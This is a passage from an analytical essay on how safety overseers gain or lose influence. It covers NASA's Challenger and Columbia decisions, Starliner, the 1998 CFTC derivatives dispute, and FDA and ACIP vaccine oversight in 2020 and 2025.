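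Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and they could not. When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on whether managers require proof of safety or proof of danger. If the evidence pointed to a one in ten chance that the joint would fail, a manager who required proof of safety would stop the launch because that risk is far too high, while one who required proof of danger would go ahead because the joint would probably hold.

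Hardy said NASA would not have launched if Thiokol had kept to its first answer. The company effectively had a veto and gave it up. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had wanted to accommodate a major customer, although Mason testified that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him. Around 11:30 that night, Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, about rough seas where the boosters would land. He did not mention the O-rings because he considered the matter settled at his own level.

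### Normalisation of deviance

The commission found that managers had failed to pass on what they knew. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan reached the less comfortable conclusion that managers had mostly followed the rules. She had expected to find that they broke them to keep to the schedule. She drew on NASA's records of the joint, the investigators' interview transcripts and her own interviews.

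In Vaughan's account, the same sequence occurred again and again:

- A test or flight showed damage that the design did not allow.
- Engineers formally recognised it as a risk.
- They studied it and found a reason to think the joint would still work.
- Managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew.

The damage accepted on one safe flight became the standard for judging the next, which Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. The O-rings, for example, should not have eroded at all, but Thiokol's tests showed that a ring could seal with an eighth of an inch cut out of it, so small amounts of erosion came to look safe. Flights continued even after a ring in another of the booster's joints lost 0.171 inches on a flight in spring 1985, when engineers had expected 0.070 at most.

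This process makes an overseer's job harder with each flight. An overseer who objects at the tenth flight implies that nine earlier reviews were wrong, and many of the people in the room signed those reviews.

Critics can point out that not everyone had come to see the damage as normal. Boisjoly warned Thiokol's management in July 1985 that a failed joint could cost lives. The commission also found that NASA had minimised the problem in briefings and reports, which sounds more like concealment than habit. Vaughan answers that managers left out what they sincerely believed was under control. That fits the commission's view that the head of space flight, Jesse Moore, was misled but not deliberately deceived. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy that night, blamed the managers who reversed the recommendation. A cultural explanation risks excusing them, since the engineers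 in the same culture objected.

The theory is also easier to apply in hindsight. By 2003 NASA had waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 shuttle components whose failure could destroy the vehicle, and most of those waivers never led to anyone being hurt. An overseer cannot use the theory to predict which accepted problem will be fatal, but it does suggest asking whether anyone has evidence that each one is safe, apart from the fact that nothing has happened yet.

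### The pictures of Columbia's wing

After Challenger, NASA created a headquarters safety office whose head reported directly to the administrator, who runs the agency. The Rogers Commission had also wanted the head to have direct authority over safety work throughout NASA and staff who did not depend on the programmes. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the head had neither.

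The shuttle programme bought safety services from the space centres and decided how much to buy, so the safety experts' jobs depended on the managers they checked. Careers in safety had lost prestige. One safety official at Johnson worked for the centre, the programme and headquarters, and had to give an independent assessment of his own work. Reviewers warned in 1990 and 1999 that safety staff lacked independence. In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety office one of the three approvals needed for a launch, so that it could stop any flight.

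On 17 January 2003, the day after Columbia's launch, engineers saw on film that a large piece of foam from the fuel tank had hit the left wing. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and managers now treated it as a maintenance problem. The engineers estimated the damage with software that Boeing had tested on debris of up to three cubic inches, though this piece was about 400 times larger.

The military could photograph the shuttle in orbit, which could have provided better evidence. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, three groups asked for pictures. The head of the team that examined launch film asked first, and contractors then asked through one of their managers. Finally, the engineers assessing the damage had Rodney Rocha, a NASA structural engineer, email his superiors to ask whether they could "petition (beg) for outside agency assistance".

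Two managers approached the Defense Department informally, and officers there began to prepare. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, then asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures. None did, and on 22 January NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it.

Ham had not asked the engineers who were studying the foam. The New York Times (2003) reported that she later said she had spent much of that day trying to find out who wanted the pictures and had learned nothing. Her account is plausible, since Rocha had sent his request through the engineering department rather than the mission's chain of command. But according to notes obtained by the board, she also said that nothing could be done even if the pictures showed damage.

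The engineers gathered that they had to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for pictures, but they could hardly do so without the pictures themselves. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and showed a colleague a printed copy, but he never sent it because he did not want to go over his managers' heads.

This time the safety staff knew about the problem. A safety manager at headquarters spoke to Bryan O'Connor, NASA's most senior safety official, about getting pictures of the shuttle, and O'Connor said he would defer to the shuttle's managers. Safety representatives attended the meetings where engineers and managers discussed the foam, but they mostly kept quiet and requested nothing, so there was nothing for managers to overrule.

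Pictures of the damage might have saved the crew of Columbia, which broke up on its way home on 1 February 2003. At the request of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA later studied how a rescue could have worked. If ground crews had worked around the clock, the shuttle Atlantis could have been ready by 10 February, five days before Columbia's astronauts would have run out of the chemical that removed carbon dioxide from their air. The board called the plan "challenging but feasible", but everything would have had to go right, and NASA would have exposed a second crew to the same foam problem.

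### The advisers resign

NASA also had outside advisers on the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three astronauts in an Apollo capsule in 1967. Its nine members could only advise. Before the Challenger accident, the panel had examined the shuttle's tyres and brakes, but apparently never the booster joint.

Before the Columbia accident, the panel warned that the shuttle faced safety problems without a bigger budget. NASA then removed five of its members and two consultants, according to a *New York Times* story relayed by Dawn. Some of those removed thought the agency wanted to suppress their criticism. NASA said it had changed the panel's charter to bring in younger and more skilled people. A sixth member, the retired admiral Bernard Kauderer, quit in protest.

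In September 2003, after criticism from the Columbia board and Congress, all nine members of NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel resigned. The chair, Shirley McCarty, wrote that this would give NASA and Congress "the freedom to revitalize the Panel", according to NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel members resign* (2003). *NASA safety panel members resign* (2003), on the news site spacetoday.net, reported that other members complained that NASA had not taken their concerns about the shuttle seriously.

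Axon's board members had resigned over a decision the company could still reverse, but NASA's advisers left seven months after the accident, too late to prevent it. The law required NASA to have a safety panel, so it had to fill the empty seats, while Axon could choose what replaced its board. By November NASA had named new members, including one from the old panel, and promised them technical support from its new engineering and safety centre, Spaceflight Now's *NASA names new safety advisory panel* reported. In 2005 Congress required the panel to send it a report every year, which gave the advisers an audience that the administrator does not control.

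### An authority with its own money

The Columbia board wanted to take certain decisions away from the shuttle's managers. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member quoted by Warwick in *Flight International*. The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Only this authority could grant waivers. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs.

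The board took the idea partly from the US Navy, whose nuclear ships had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. It also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks rockets for the Air Force. The launches it checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. These failure rates are weak evidence that independent checks make launches safer, because the rockets also differed. The shuttle had failed on two of 113 flights, or 1.8%, under the safety system the board condemned.

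NASA first gave the new authority to its chief engineer, who appointed senior specialists to rule on waivers in their fields. Michael Griffin, who became administrator in 2005, replaced this with a system based in the space centres, with separate branches for engineering, safety, and crew health. A large programme has a chief engineer and a chief safety officer who work beside its manager every day. They answer to their centre and to headquarters, and are paid from outside the programme's budget. The manager can accept a safety risk only if the technical authorities agree that it is acceptable and the people exposed to it consent. If they can't agree, the question goes up to the administrator.

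This arrangement kept the separate funding but gave up the separate organisation. Specialists inside a programme hear about problems early, unlike the safety staff of 1986. However, the chain now includes centre directors, who want their centres' projects to fly. NASA had also softened some of its other promises after Columbia. A critique of the return to flight, published by SpaceRef, warned that turning requirements into goals "sends a strong message to everyone that nothing is mandatory".

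NASA also set up a formal procedure for dissent. An employee who thinks a decision is seriously wrong can ask for a review. Both sides write down the facts they agree on, and each sets out its position and reasons. The next level of management then makes and records a decision. A dissenter who still disagrees can appeal level by level, up to the administrator. The procedure would have suited Rocha, because appeals follow the chain of command, which he was reluctant to break.

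In June 2006, before a flight of the shuttle Discovery, O'Connor, who had deferred to managers in 2003, recorded that he was against launching. So did the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese. Both feared that foam could still come off parts of the tank. Griffin overruled them, arguing that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could wait at the International Space Station for rescue. O'Connor and Scolese did not fight the decision because the crew had that refuge. Discovery flew safely in July.

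One safe flight doesn't prove Griffin right, just as 24 safe flights didn't prove the O-rings sound. Griffin made his decision knowing the objections, and he had to defend it in public. In 1986, Moore and Aldrich decided without knowing the objections to launching. The procedure gets an objection to the person who can act on it but does not give the safety office a veto.

### Starliner

Boeing built the Starliner capsule to carry astronauts to the space station under a NASA contract. Its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, launched on 5 June 2024 for a stay of 8 to 14 days. On the way, helium leaked from the propulsion system and several thrusters cut out, so the capsule lost some of its ability to manoeuvre. Thrusters had also failed on an uncrewed test flight in 2022, and NASA knew about one helium leak before the launch and had accepted it.

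Boeing was confident that Starliner could bring the crew home. NASA's engineers tested thrusters on the ground all summer, but they could not predict well enough how the capsule's own thrusters would behave. On 24 August NASA decided to send Starliner back empty, and officials said the agency's decision-makers had agreed unanimously. The capsule landed safely in September. Wilmore and Williams came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

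In 2024 Boeing was confident that Starliner could bring its crew home safely, but it had to prove this to NASA and could not. The burden of proof had been the opposite before Challenger's launch in 1986, when Morton Thiokol was worried and had to show that the launch was dangerous. Starliner's safe landing without its crew suggests that they would probably have survived the trip, but NASA could not have known that in August.

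The technical authorities' share of the credit is harder to judge. The astronauts could wait at the station and return in another company's capsule, which made caution easier. The administrator, Bill Nelson, had flown on the last shuttle mission before Challenger's, and he cited both shuttle accidents when he announced the decision. Because he and the safety staff wanted the same thing, the case does not show whether the staff could have stopped an administrator who wanted to bring the crew home in Starliner.

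NASA's own investigation was much harsher about the rest of the mission. The investigation team finished its report in November 2025, according to Space & Defense's *NASA Releases Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation*. The report, as quoted by Smithsonian magazine, found that a mix of hardware failures, gaps in testing, and "leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns" had put the crew at unacceptable risk. Jared Isaacman, who had since become administrator, released it on 19 February 2026. He said the most troubling failure was in "decision-making and leadership", Scientific American reported, and he traced mistakes back to the start of the programme, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*. In NASA's announcement, he accepted part of the blame on behalf of the agency, which had approved the capsule and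 launched two people in it.

Isaacman also classified the flight as a Type A mishap, NASA's most serious category, which includes the two shuttle accidents. He said NASA should have done so from the start, and blamed internal pressure to keep Boeing on board and flights on schedule, according to ClickOrlando (2026). A serious mishap calls for an inquiry by people from outside the programme, but NASA did not charter the investigating team until 2025. By not classifying the flight as a mishap, managers could keep the question among themselves without overruling anyone.

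Isaacman had his own reasons to be severe. His predecessors had made the decisions, and he had twice flown in space as a customer of SpaceX, Boeing's rival. But the investigators finished their work before he took office, so he could not have steered their findings. NASASpaceflight (2026) reported that he also told staff the advisory panel would brief Congress within a week.

The safeguards thus worked when NASA had to decide about the return, when the danger to the crew was obvious and the public was watching. They worked less well earlier, when managers accepted the problems with the thrusters and the leak, and afterwards, when managers decided how to classify the event. The right fix depends on what the safety officers did at those two points. If they objected and were overruled, they need more power, such as the third key proposed in 2002. If they agreed or kept quiet, more power would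 not have helped, because separate funding had not been enough to make them challenge their colleagues.

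## The US derivatives regulator overruled in 1998

NASA's safety staff lost influence partly by keeping quiet. Brooksley Born, who ran the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) from 1996 to 1999, raised her concern in public, but her agency still lost authority. In May 1998 the CFTC published a paper asking whether a fast-growing type of derivative needed new rules. In October Congress barred the agency from writing such rules for six months, although a large user of those derivatives had nearly collapsed in the meantime.

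### Seventy-five questions

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. In a swap, for example, a company with a variable-rate loan can agree to pay a bank a fixed rate and receive the variable one. Futures are standardised derivatives that trade on exchanges supervised by the CFTC, whereas "over-the-counter" derivatives are private deals in which each side bears the risk that the other will not pay.

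In 1993 the CFTC exempted most swaps between large, sophisticated parties from its rules, except the bans on fraud and manipulation. *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), the CFTC paper that started the dispute, reported that the main kinds of over-the-counter contract covered $28.7 trillion by mid-1997, about two and a half times as much as at the end of 1994. The parties calculate their payments on that sum, but the contracts themselves were worth about 3% of it, or $860 billion.

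The commissioners wrote that they had "no preconceived result in mind". They asked 75 questions, some about loosening the rules and others about tightening them, and promised that any new restriction would apply only to future contracts. Three of the four commissioners voted to publish, while Barbara Holum objected that the paper explored kinds of regulation that might not suit a private market.

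Born already knew that more powerful officials opposed it. She belonged to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets with Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Project On Government Oversight's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* describes an unknown note-taker's handwritten notes of the group's April meeting, in which Rubin said the financial community was "petrified" and warned that the Treasury would publicly deny the CFTC's jurisdiction. Born thought he was asking her agency not to uphold the law. According to Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading*, Rubin's deputy, Lawrence Summers, reportedly phoned her to say that 13 bankers in his office were predicting the worst financial crisis since the Second World War.

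On 7 May, the day the CFTC released the paper, Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt (1998) expressed "grave concerns" in their *Joint Statement*, questioned the agency's jurisdiction and said they were prepared to seek legislation. Few people in Washington had more prestige. Rubin had spent most of his career at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, the economy was booming, and a congressman would soon call Greenspan the most highly regarded regulator in the financial markets.

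### The case against asking

Opponents mainly argued that the paper threatened existing contracts. American law generally required futures to trade on exchanges. Hawke, a Treasury under secretary, told a House committee that Congress had greatly expanded the CFTC's authority in 1974 without defining a futures contract, so nobody knew for certain whether swaps were futures. If they were not, the CFTC had no power over them as futures, but if they were, some might be illegal, because the CFTC could not exempt futures on certain securities, such as company shares, from the exchange requirement.

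Suppose a bank owes $50 million on a swap tied to a company's share price. If the CFTC treated swaps as futures, the bank could refuse to pay and ask a court to declare the contract void. The CFTC wrote in its paper that it was not changing the status of any contract, but that statement could not bind a court.

For ten years, regulators had left open the question of whether swaps were futures. In his *Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Agriculture, Nutrition, and Forestry*, Summers argued that the CFTC's paper upset this "fragile consensus", because the agency would have no reason to consider rules for swaps unless it thought they were futures. He also feared the business would move abroad, thought large financial institutions could protect themselves, and wanted Congress to decide.

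In *Testimony of Brooksley Born* (1998), Born answered that the Working Group itself had told Congress in 1994 that the CFTC could always add conditions to its exemptions. In March 1998, Rubin wrote on the group's behalf that each agency would decide its own role. The SEC and a Treasury office were preparing their own derivatives rules, but the Treasury's bill would stop only the CFTC. Born had seen no evidence that the paper had disturbed the market, and Summers's evidence was mostly second-hand reports of firms delaying deals or moving business abroad.

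The legal danger was real for some contracts, but Congress could have removed it by declaring those contracts valid. The three officials proposed doing that temporarily, and also proposed barring the CFTC from writing new rules. The case for the bar was weaker because it rested on the fear that merely discussing regulation would frighten the market. Sarah Rosen, a White House adviser, pointed out the problem in an internal email found by the Project On Government Oversight: "By this argument, we could never discuss possible regulation of any market."

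Summers also told the senators that supporters of regulation "must bear the burden of demonstrating that need". But nobody had to report their private contracts to the CFTC, which had published the paper partly to learn about them. Columbia's engineers had faced a similar difficulty when they had to show that they needed pictures without having the pictures.

### The fund that nearly failed

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, an investment firm for wealthy clients, with two Nobel laureates among its partners. At the end of 1997 it had $4.7 billion of its own capital and about $129 billion in investments, so losing less than 4% on those investments would have wiped out its capital. It also held derivatives with a reported face value of $1.25 trillion. After Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998, LTCM lost most of its capital.

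On 23 September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought the fund's main creditors together, and 14 firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion for a 90% stake. The bank's president judged in *Statement by William J. McDonough* (1998) that a disorderly collapse would have posed "unacceptable risks to the American economy". Greenspan put the chance of wider damage well below 50%, but still high enough to worry him.

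Born's questions now looked much more reasonable, because no federal regulator had received reports on LTCM's private contracts, and the banks that traded with it had not known how much it owed to others. At a hearing on 1 October, recorded in the House Banking Committee's *Hedge Fund Operations* (1998), the chairman, Jim Leach, told Born she was welcome to claim some vindication. She replied, "I certainly will not do so," and called the episode a wake-up call.

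The day before, the Treasury Department (1998) had written to Leach urging Congress to pass the restriction on the CFTC anyway. Congress did so that month, in an agriculture spending bill. The moratorium barred the CFTC from proposing or adopting new swaps rules until 30 March 1999, except in limited circumstances such as an emergency. The CFTC had already promised in July to propose none until Congress reconvened in 1999, so the law added only a few months. But it turned Born's concession into a public defeat and showed the market that Congress would side with her opponents.

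### Why the rescue did not help Born

The rescue worked, so LTCM remained a near miss. Greenspan told the committee that he was surprised there had not been more such failures, and that existing supervision was "quite adequate". He treated the system's survival as evidence that it was safe, as NASA's managers had with the O-rings.

Careless lending by banks could also explain LTCM's troubles. On that view, the remedy was better supervision by the Federal Reserve and other bank regulators, and new derivatives rules were unnecessary. The evidence fits Born's explanation as well, because the lenders would have had a better chance of spotting the danger if LTCM had been required to report its private contracts.

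The CFTC's conduct gave critics another argument. LTCM was registered with the agency, and Leach complained that it could have examined the fund's books and apparently had not. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CFTC Knew of Hedge Fund's Huge Debts*, it emerged in November that LTCM had sent the CFTC a document in March showing that the fund had borrowed $25 for every dollar of capital. Born said the figures were out of date by the summer, and that the law barred her staff from sharing them unless another regulator asked. Even if she was right about the law, it was now harder to argue that the CFTC should receive more information.

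Her opponents also investigated what had gone wrong. Rubin, as chairman of the Working Group, ordered a study of hedge funds, and the heads of the two congressional agriculture committees asked the group to study over-the-counter derivatives too. Senator Richard Lugar, one of the two, later told a Senate hearing that they had made the request after Russia's default and LTCM's near-collapse, and because the CFTC might try to regulate the contracts unilaterally. While officials were drafting the hedge fund report, a White House economist recommended blaming financial innovation for outdated rules, because this "absolves us of regulating badly in the past".

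Greenspan's reputation gave him enough diffuse support, in Easton's sense, to survive his own mistake. A week before the rescue he had told the House committee that hedge funds were "very strongly regulated by those who lend the money". When a congressman reminded him of this on 1 October, he said he would give the same answer again. Leach still thought it wiser to leave any limits on such lending to institutions such as the Federal Reserve. Born had too little diffuse support to benefit from being right.

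Industry opposition clearly mattered. Dealers earned a record $2.35 billion from trading over-the-counter derivatives in the first quarter of 1998, and the Securities Industry Association was still sending the CFTC its objections three weeks after the rescue. Rubin later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crash, that he had not opposed regulating derivatives but that the industry's resistance was too strong to overcome. That account shifts the blame from Rubin, who had himself added to the resistance in 1998. Greenspan seems to have acted mainly from conviction. He told the committee that the moratorium had grown out of the three officials' own request, and that he "couldn't care less" about the individuals in the industry.

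The CFTC was overruled more because it was isolated than because the boom made regulation seem unnecessary. The boom cannot be the main reason, because Congress passed the moratorium while markets were in turmoil. Nobody else in the Working Group supported Born, one of her own commissioners had voted against the paper, and Rosen kept her doubts inside the White House. The officials who reviewed Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, by contrast, had allies among the manufacturers. If even one of the other three regulators had backed Born, Congress would have had to choose between experts, but without that disagreement it could do what the industry wanted on expert advice.

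### The law of 2000

Born left office in June 1999. That November the Working Group recommended excluding many financial derivatives from the CFTC's oversight. The group's findings were unanimous, so Born's successor, William Rainer, supported them. The agency had thus lost its authority first when Congress overruled it and then when its new chairman took the other side.

In December 2000 Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, and President Clinton signed it. The act removed most over-the-counter financial derivatives between large parties from the CFTC's control and protected them from the legal challenges that Summers had feared. The SEC, whose chairman had joined the objection in 1998, got little more than the power to pursue fraud and manipulation in swaps based on securities. The CFTC could no longer reconsider whether to regulate these derivatives, even under a chairman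 who agreed with Born.

The market then grew from $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to $673 trillion in June 2008. The insurer AIG had used credit default swaps, derivatives that pay out when a borrower defaults, to insure other firms against losses on mortgage investments. When those investments lost value in 2008, AIG could not meet its obligations, and the government bailed it out.

### Whether Born was right

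In 2011 the majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the 2000 law "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". Born was one of the commissioners, so this was not an independent judgment on her dispute. Born (2013) later blamed decades of deregulation and the failure to regulate new markets for the financial system's fragility. In 2010 Gary Gensler, then chairman of the CFTC, had also said that derivatives "played a central role", though he named them as one cause among many (*Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, 2010).

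The commission's four Republicans dissented. Three put more weight on a worldwide credit bubble and the housing bubble. The fourth, Peter Wallison, blamed government housing policy and argued that AIG was the only firm known to have failed because of credit default swaps. But AIG's failure threatened the banks it had insured, so the government stepped in. Derivatives probably did not cause the fall in house prices, but they concentrated some of the resulting losses in a firm that could not pay.

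It is less certain that Born's paper would have led to rules that prevented this. Hawke thought credit derivatives were among the contracts that might become illegal if the CFTC treated swaps as futures, so Congress would probably have had to change the law before the agency could regulate them properly. Summers was therefore right that Congress had to settle the matter. He later told the inquiry that the risks could not necessarily have been foreseen years earlier, but that by 2008 the rules were "manifestly inadequate". Clinton said in 2010 that his advisers had been wrong about derivatives and he had been wrong to listen to them.

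In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which gave the CFTC authority over most swaps and the SEC authority over those based on single securities. The act required dealers to register, hold capital, keep records and report their trades. It also required many standardised swaps to go through a clearing house, which stands between the two sides and collects collateral from both. The CFTC had asked about all of these subjects in 1998.

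A correct warning about a rare disaster can easily look wrong for years, much as the shuttle flew safely 24 times before Challenger. In Born's case the disaster came, and it restored the agency's formal power. But by then Born had been out of office for more than a decade, and Gensler, who put the new rules into effect, had been a senior Treasury official when the 2000 law passed.

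## US vaccine oversight in 2020 and 2025

Born's agency had no allies in government when Congress overruled it. In the autumn of 2020 another American regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), faced a president who wanted a Covid-19 vaccine before the election on 3 November. The FDA had allies, and it kept to its safety standard. Five years later, under the same president, a new health secretary removed every member of the committee that advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines. He did this in one day, and the advisers could not stop him. The CDC is part of the same department as the FDA.

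### Reputation and its audiences

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter attributed the FDA's power over drug companies to its reputation, meaning its audiences' beliefs about its abilities, purposes and duties. He wrote that an audience can judge whether an agency does its job well, whether it protects people, whether its science is good, and whether it follows the law and its own rules.

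The FDA owes much of its reputation to Frances Kelsey, a reviewer who, starting in 1960, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide despite repeated pressure from the company that wanted to sell it. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs work, and the agency gained formal power and a reputation for standing firm. Carpenter argues that companies have since accepted decisions they might otherwise have fought, because doctors, investors and politicians would believe the agency.

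Reputation in this sense resembles diffuse support, but Carpenter divides it into parts, and an agency can lose one while keeping another. For example, an agency that rushes out a treatment in an epidemic may look compassionate to patients but careless to scientists.

Concern for reputation also tends to make a regulator wait too long to approve drugs, because the victims of a harmful drug can be identified and may take legal action, while most of the people who died waiting for a good one cannot be identified. Economists have made this complaint about the FDA for decades.

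### Two bad authorisations

In a declared emergency, the FDA can let doctors use a product it has not fully approved. It needs only evidence that the product may work and that its likely benefits outweigh its risks. On 28 March 2020 the agency issued an emergency authorisation for hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had been praising for more than a week. The authorisation rested on thin evidence and covered only hospital patients who could not join a trial. In June a large British trial found that the drug did not reduce deaths, and the FDA withdrew the authorisation on 15 June.

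The second case did more damage. On 22 August 2020, Trump accused the "deep state" at the FDA of delaying trials until after the election. The next day, on the eve of the Republican convention, the agency authorised plasma from recovered patients as a treatment. The commissioner, Stephen Hahn, told reporters at the White House that plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 Covid patients.

In the study behind the claim, 8.9% of patients who received plasma rich in antibodies died within a week, compared with 13.7% of those whose plasma had few. The difference is 4.8 percentage points, so at best the antibody-rich plasma saved about five patients in a hundred. Hahn had mistaken the relative reduction (4.8 ÷ 13.7 = 35%) for the number of patients saved per hundred. The study also had no untreated group, so it could not show that plasma was better than no plasma. Hahn conceded the next day that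 the criticism was "entirely justified".

In September 2020, 62% of Americans told the health research organisation KFF that they worried political pressure would make the FDA rush a vaccine. The share who told the Pew Research Center that they would definitely or probably get vaccinated fell from 72% in May to 51% in September.

### Two months of follow-up

The FDA had announced in June that a vaccine would have to be at least 50% effective. In September its staff added a safety rule that, for emergency authorisation, a company would need to follow at least half of its trial volunteers for at least two months after their last dose. Officials reasoned that serious reactions to a vaccine usually appear within six weeks.

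The rule meant that Pfizer, whose vaccine was the furthest ahead, could not qualify before the election. It began its main trial on 27 July and gave the two doses three weeks apart, so even the first volunteer would not reach two months after the second dose until 17 October. Pfizer was still recruiting in September, so half of its volunteers could not reach that point until about the middle of November. Trump saw this, and told reporters that the White House "may or may not approve" the rule and that it sounded like a political move.

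The FDA had sent the rule to the White House for clearance, and officials there held it for about two weeks. The *New York Times* reported that Mark Meadows, the president's chief of staff, was among those blocking it. But the FDA always posts the briefing papers for meetings of its outside committee of vaccine advisers, so staff were able to publish the two-month criterion on 6 October in the papers for the committee's 22 October meeting. The White House cleared the rule the same day, and Trump called it "another political hit job".

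Publication did not reduce the formal powers of the president's side. The law gives the health secretary the power to issue emergency authorisations, which he delegates to the FDA, so he could have taken the decision back. But he would then have had to authorise a vaccine that anyone could see had missed a numerical standard. Before 6 October, an early authorisation might have looked like a disagreement between experts.

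On 8 September 2020 the chief executives of nine vaccine developers, including Pfizer, Moderna and Johnson & Johnson, pledged not to seek authorisation until a large trial had met the requirements of regulators such as the FDA. The pledge helped the FDA, because the White House could not easily authorise a vaccine that no company had submitted. The companies had commercial reasons to sign. Healthy people would accept a vaccine only if they trusted it, and a joint pledge meant that no company had to fear a rival would go first with weaker evidence.

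The FDA's career staff, who keep their jobs when presidents change, also spoke out publicly. In August Peter Marks, who ran the division that reviews vaccines, told Reuters that he would resign if the agency authorised an unproven vaccine. In September eight senior career officials published an article in *USA Today* promising to follow the science. Unlike Axon's advisers, Marks had said in advance what he would do if he was ignored.

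The outside advisers debated the standard at the October meeting, which anyone could watch online. On 10 December they spent a day on Pfizer's data and voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks. The vote did not bind the FDA. Some of those who voted no said during the broadcast that they objected mainly to including 16- and 17-year-olds.

The last pressure came the next day, when the *Washington Post* reported that Meadows had told Hahn to authorise the vaccine by that evening or offer his resignation. Hahn said this account of the call was untrue and that Meadows had encouraged him to keep working fast. Trump publicly called the FDA a "big, old, slow turtle". The agency issued the authorisation that night, apparently some hours earlier than planned. Pfizer had already met the standard and the advisers had voted, so the threat, if Meadows made it, changed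 only the timing.

### Whether the wait was worth it

Public confidence recovered. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans willing to be vaccinated rose from 50% in late September to 58% between 19 October and 1 November, and to 63% in late November. Pew's figure rose from 51% to 60%. The rise to 63% may owe more to Pfizer's strong results, announced on 9 November, than to the FDA. The 58% figure is better evidence that the FDA helped, because Gallup recorded it after the FDA published its rule but before the results and the election. Still, much else happened that October, including Trump's illness, and the polls cannot separate the effects of these events from the FDA's.

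Trump was right that the rule put a vaccine out of reach before the election, whatever the officials' motives. More than 2,000 Americans a day were dying of Covid by early December, and Britain authorised Pfizer's vaccine nine days before the United States. The wait also could not catch every side effect. Inflammation of the heart muscle, a rare side effect mostly in young men, became apparent only in 2021, after millions of doses.

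Public trust in the COVID-19 vaccines mattered less at first, when doses were so scarce that even a half-willing public would have used them all. By spring 2021 supply was overtaking demand, and each additional person who trusted the vaccines was another person vaccinated. The FDA's caution probably led to some deaths in December 2020 and prevented others later, but nobody can say with confidence how the numbers compare.

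### Seventeen members in one day

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the CDC on who should get which vaccines and when. The health secretary appoints its outside experts, and the CDC's director can reject their advice. Still, private insurers must by law cover vaccines that the committee recommends, at no charge to the patient. The committee also decides which vaccines the federal Vaccines for Children programme buys for about half of the country's children.

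Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025. During Kennedy's confirmation, Senator Bill Cassidy said Kennedy had promised to keep the committee unchanged. On 27 May Kennedy ordered the CDC to stop recommending Covid vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. The judge in the resulting lawsuit wrote that the government did not dispute that Kennedy had bypassed the committee (Murphy 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). On 9 June Kennedy removed all 17 committee members.

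Kennedy wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that he had dismissed the members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee (ACIP) because it suffered from persistent conflicts of interest and had become a rubber stamp for new vaccines. His evidence was real but old. A congressional inquiry in 2000 had found that four of the eight members who voted on a rotavirus vaccine in 1997 had financial ties to companies developing rival versions. In 2009 the health department's inspector general reported that 97% of the disclosure forms he checked had gaps, but the forms covered many CDC committees, and an incomplete form doesn't show that a member had a conflict. Kanter and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in August 2025 that the share of ACIP members who reported a conflict had fallen from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. At 5%, a committee of 17 would have about one such member, whom Kennedy could have barred from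 a vote.

Kennedy's department also gave a second reason, which better explains the scale of the removals. The Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024, so President Trump's appointees would not have formed a majority until 2028. An elected government can fairly complain about that, but long, overlapping terms are meant to have this effect. The government also didn't need a majority on the committee to get its way on any one vaccine, as Kennedy had shown in May.

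Kennedy's concern about trust also had some basis. The share of kindergartners with both measles shots had fallen from about 95% before the pandemic to under 93%, so the old committee's authority was already weakening among parents. Whether a new committee could restore that authority depended on its members.

### What the new committee did

Kennedy named eight replacements within two days. Murphy describes their main votes:

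- In June 2025 the committee recommended against flu vaccines that contain the preservative thimerosal.
- In September it stopped recommending the Covid vaccine routinely, and left the choice to patients and their doctors.
- In December it voted 8 to 3 to make hepatitis B vaccination an individual decision for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus, including the dose that American hospitals had long given at birth.

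At the September meeting, the members also advised against giving children under four a combined shot for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, and postponed the vote on hepatitis B vaccination (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here’s What to Know*).

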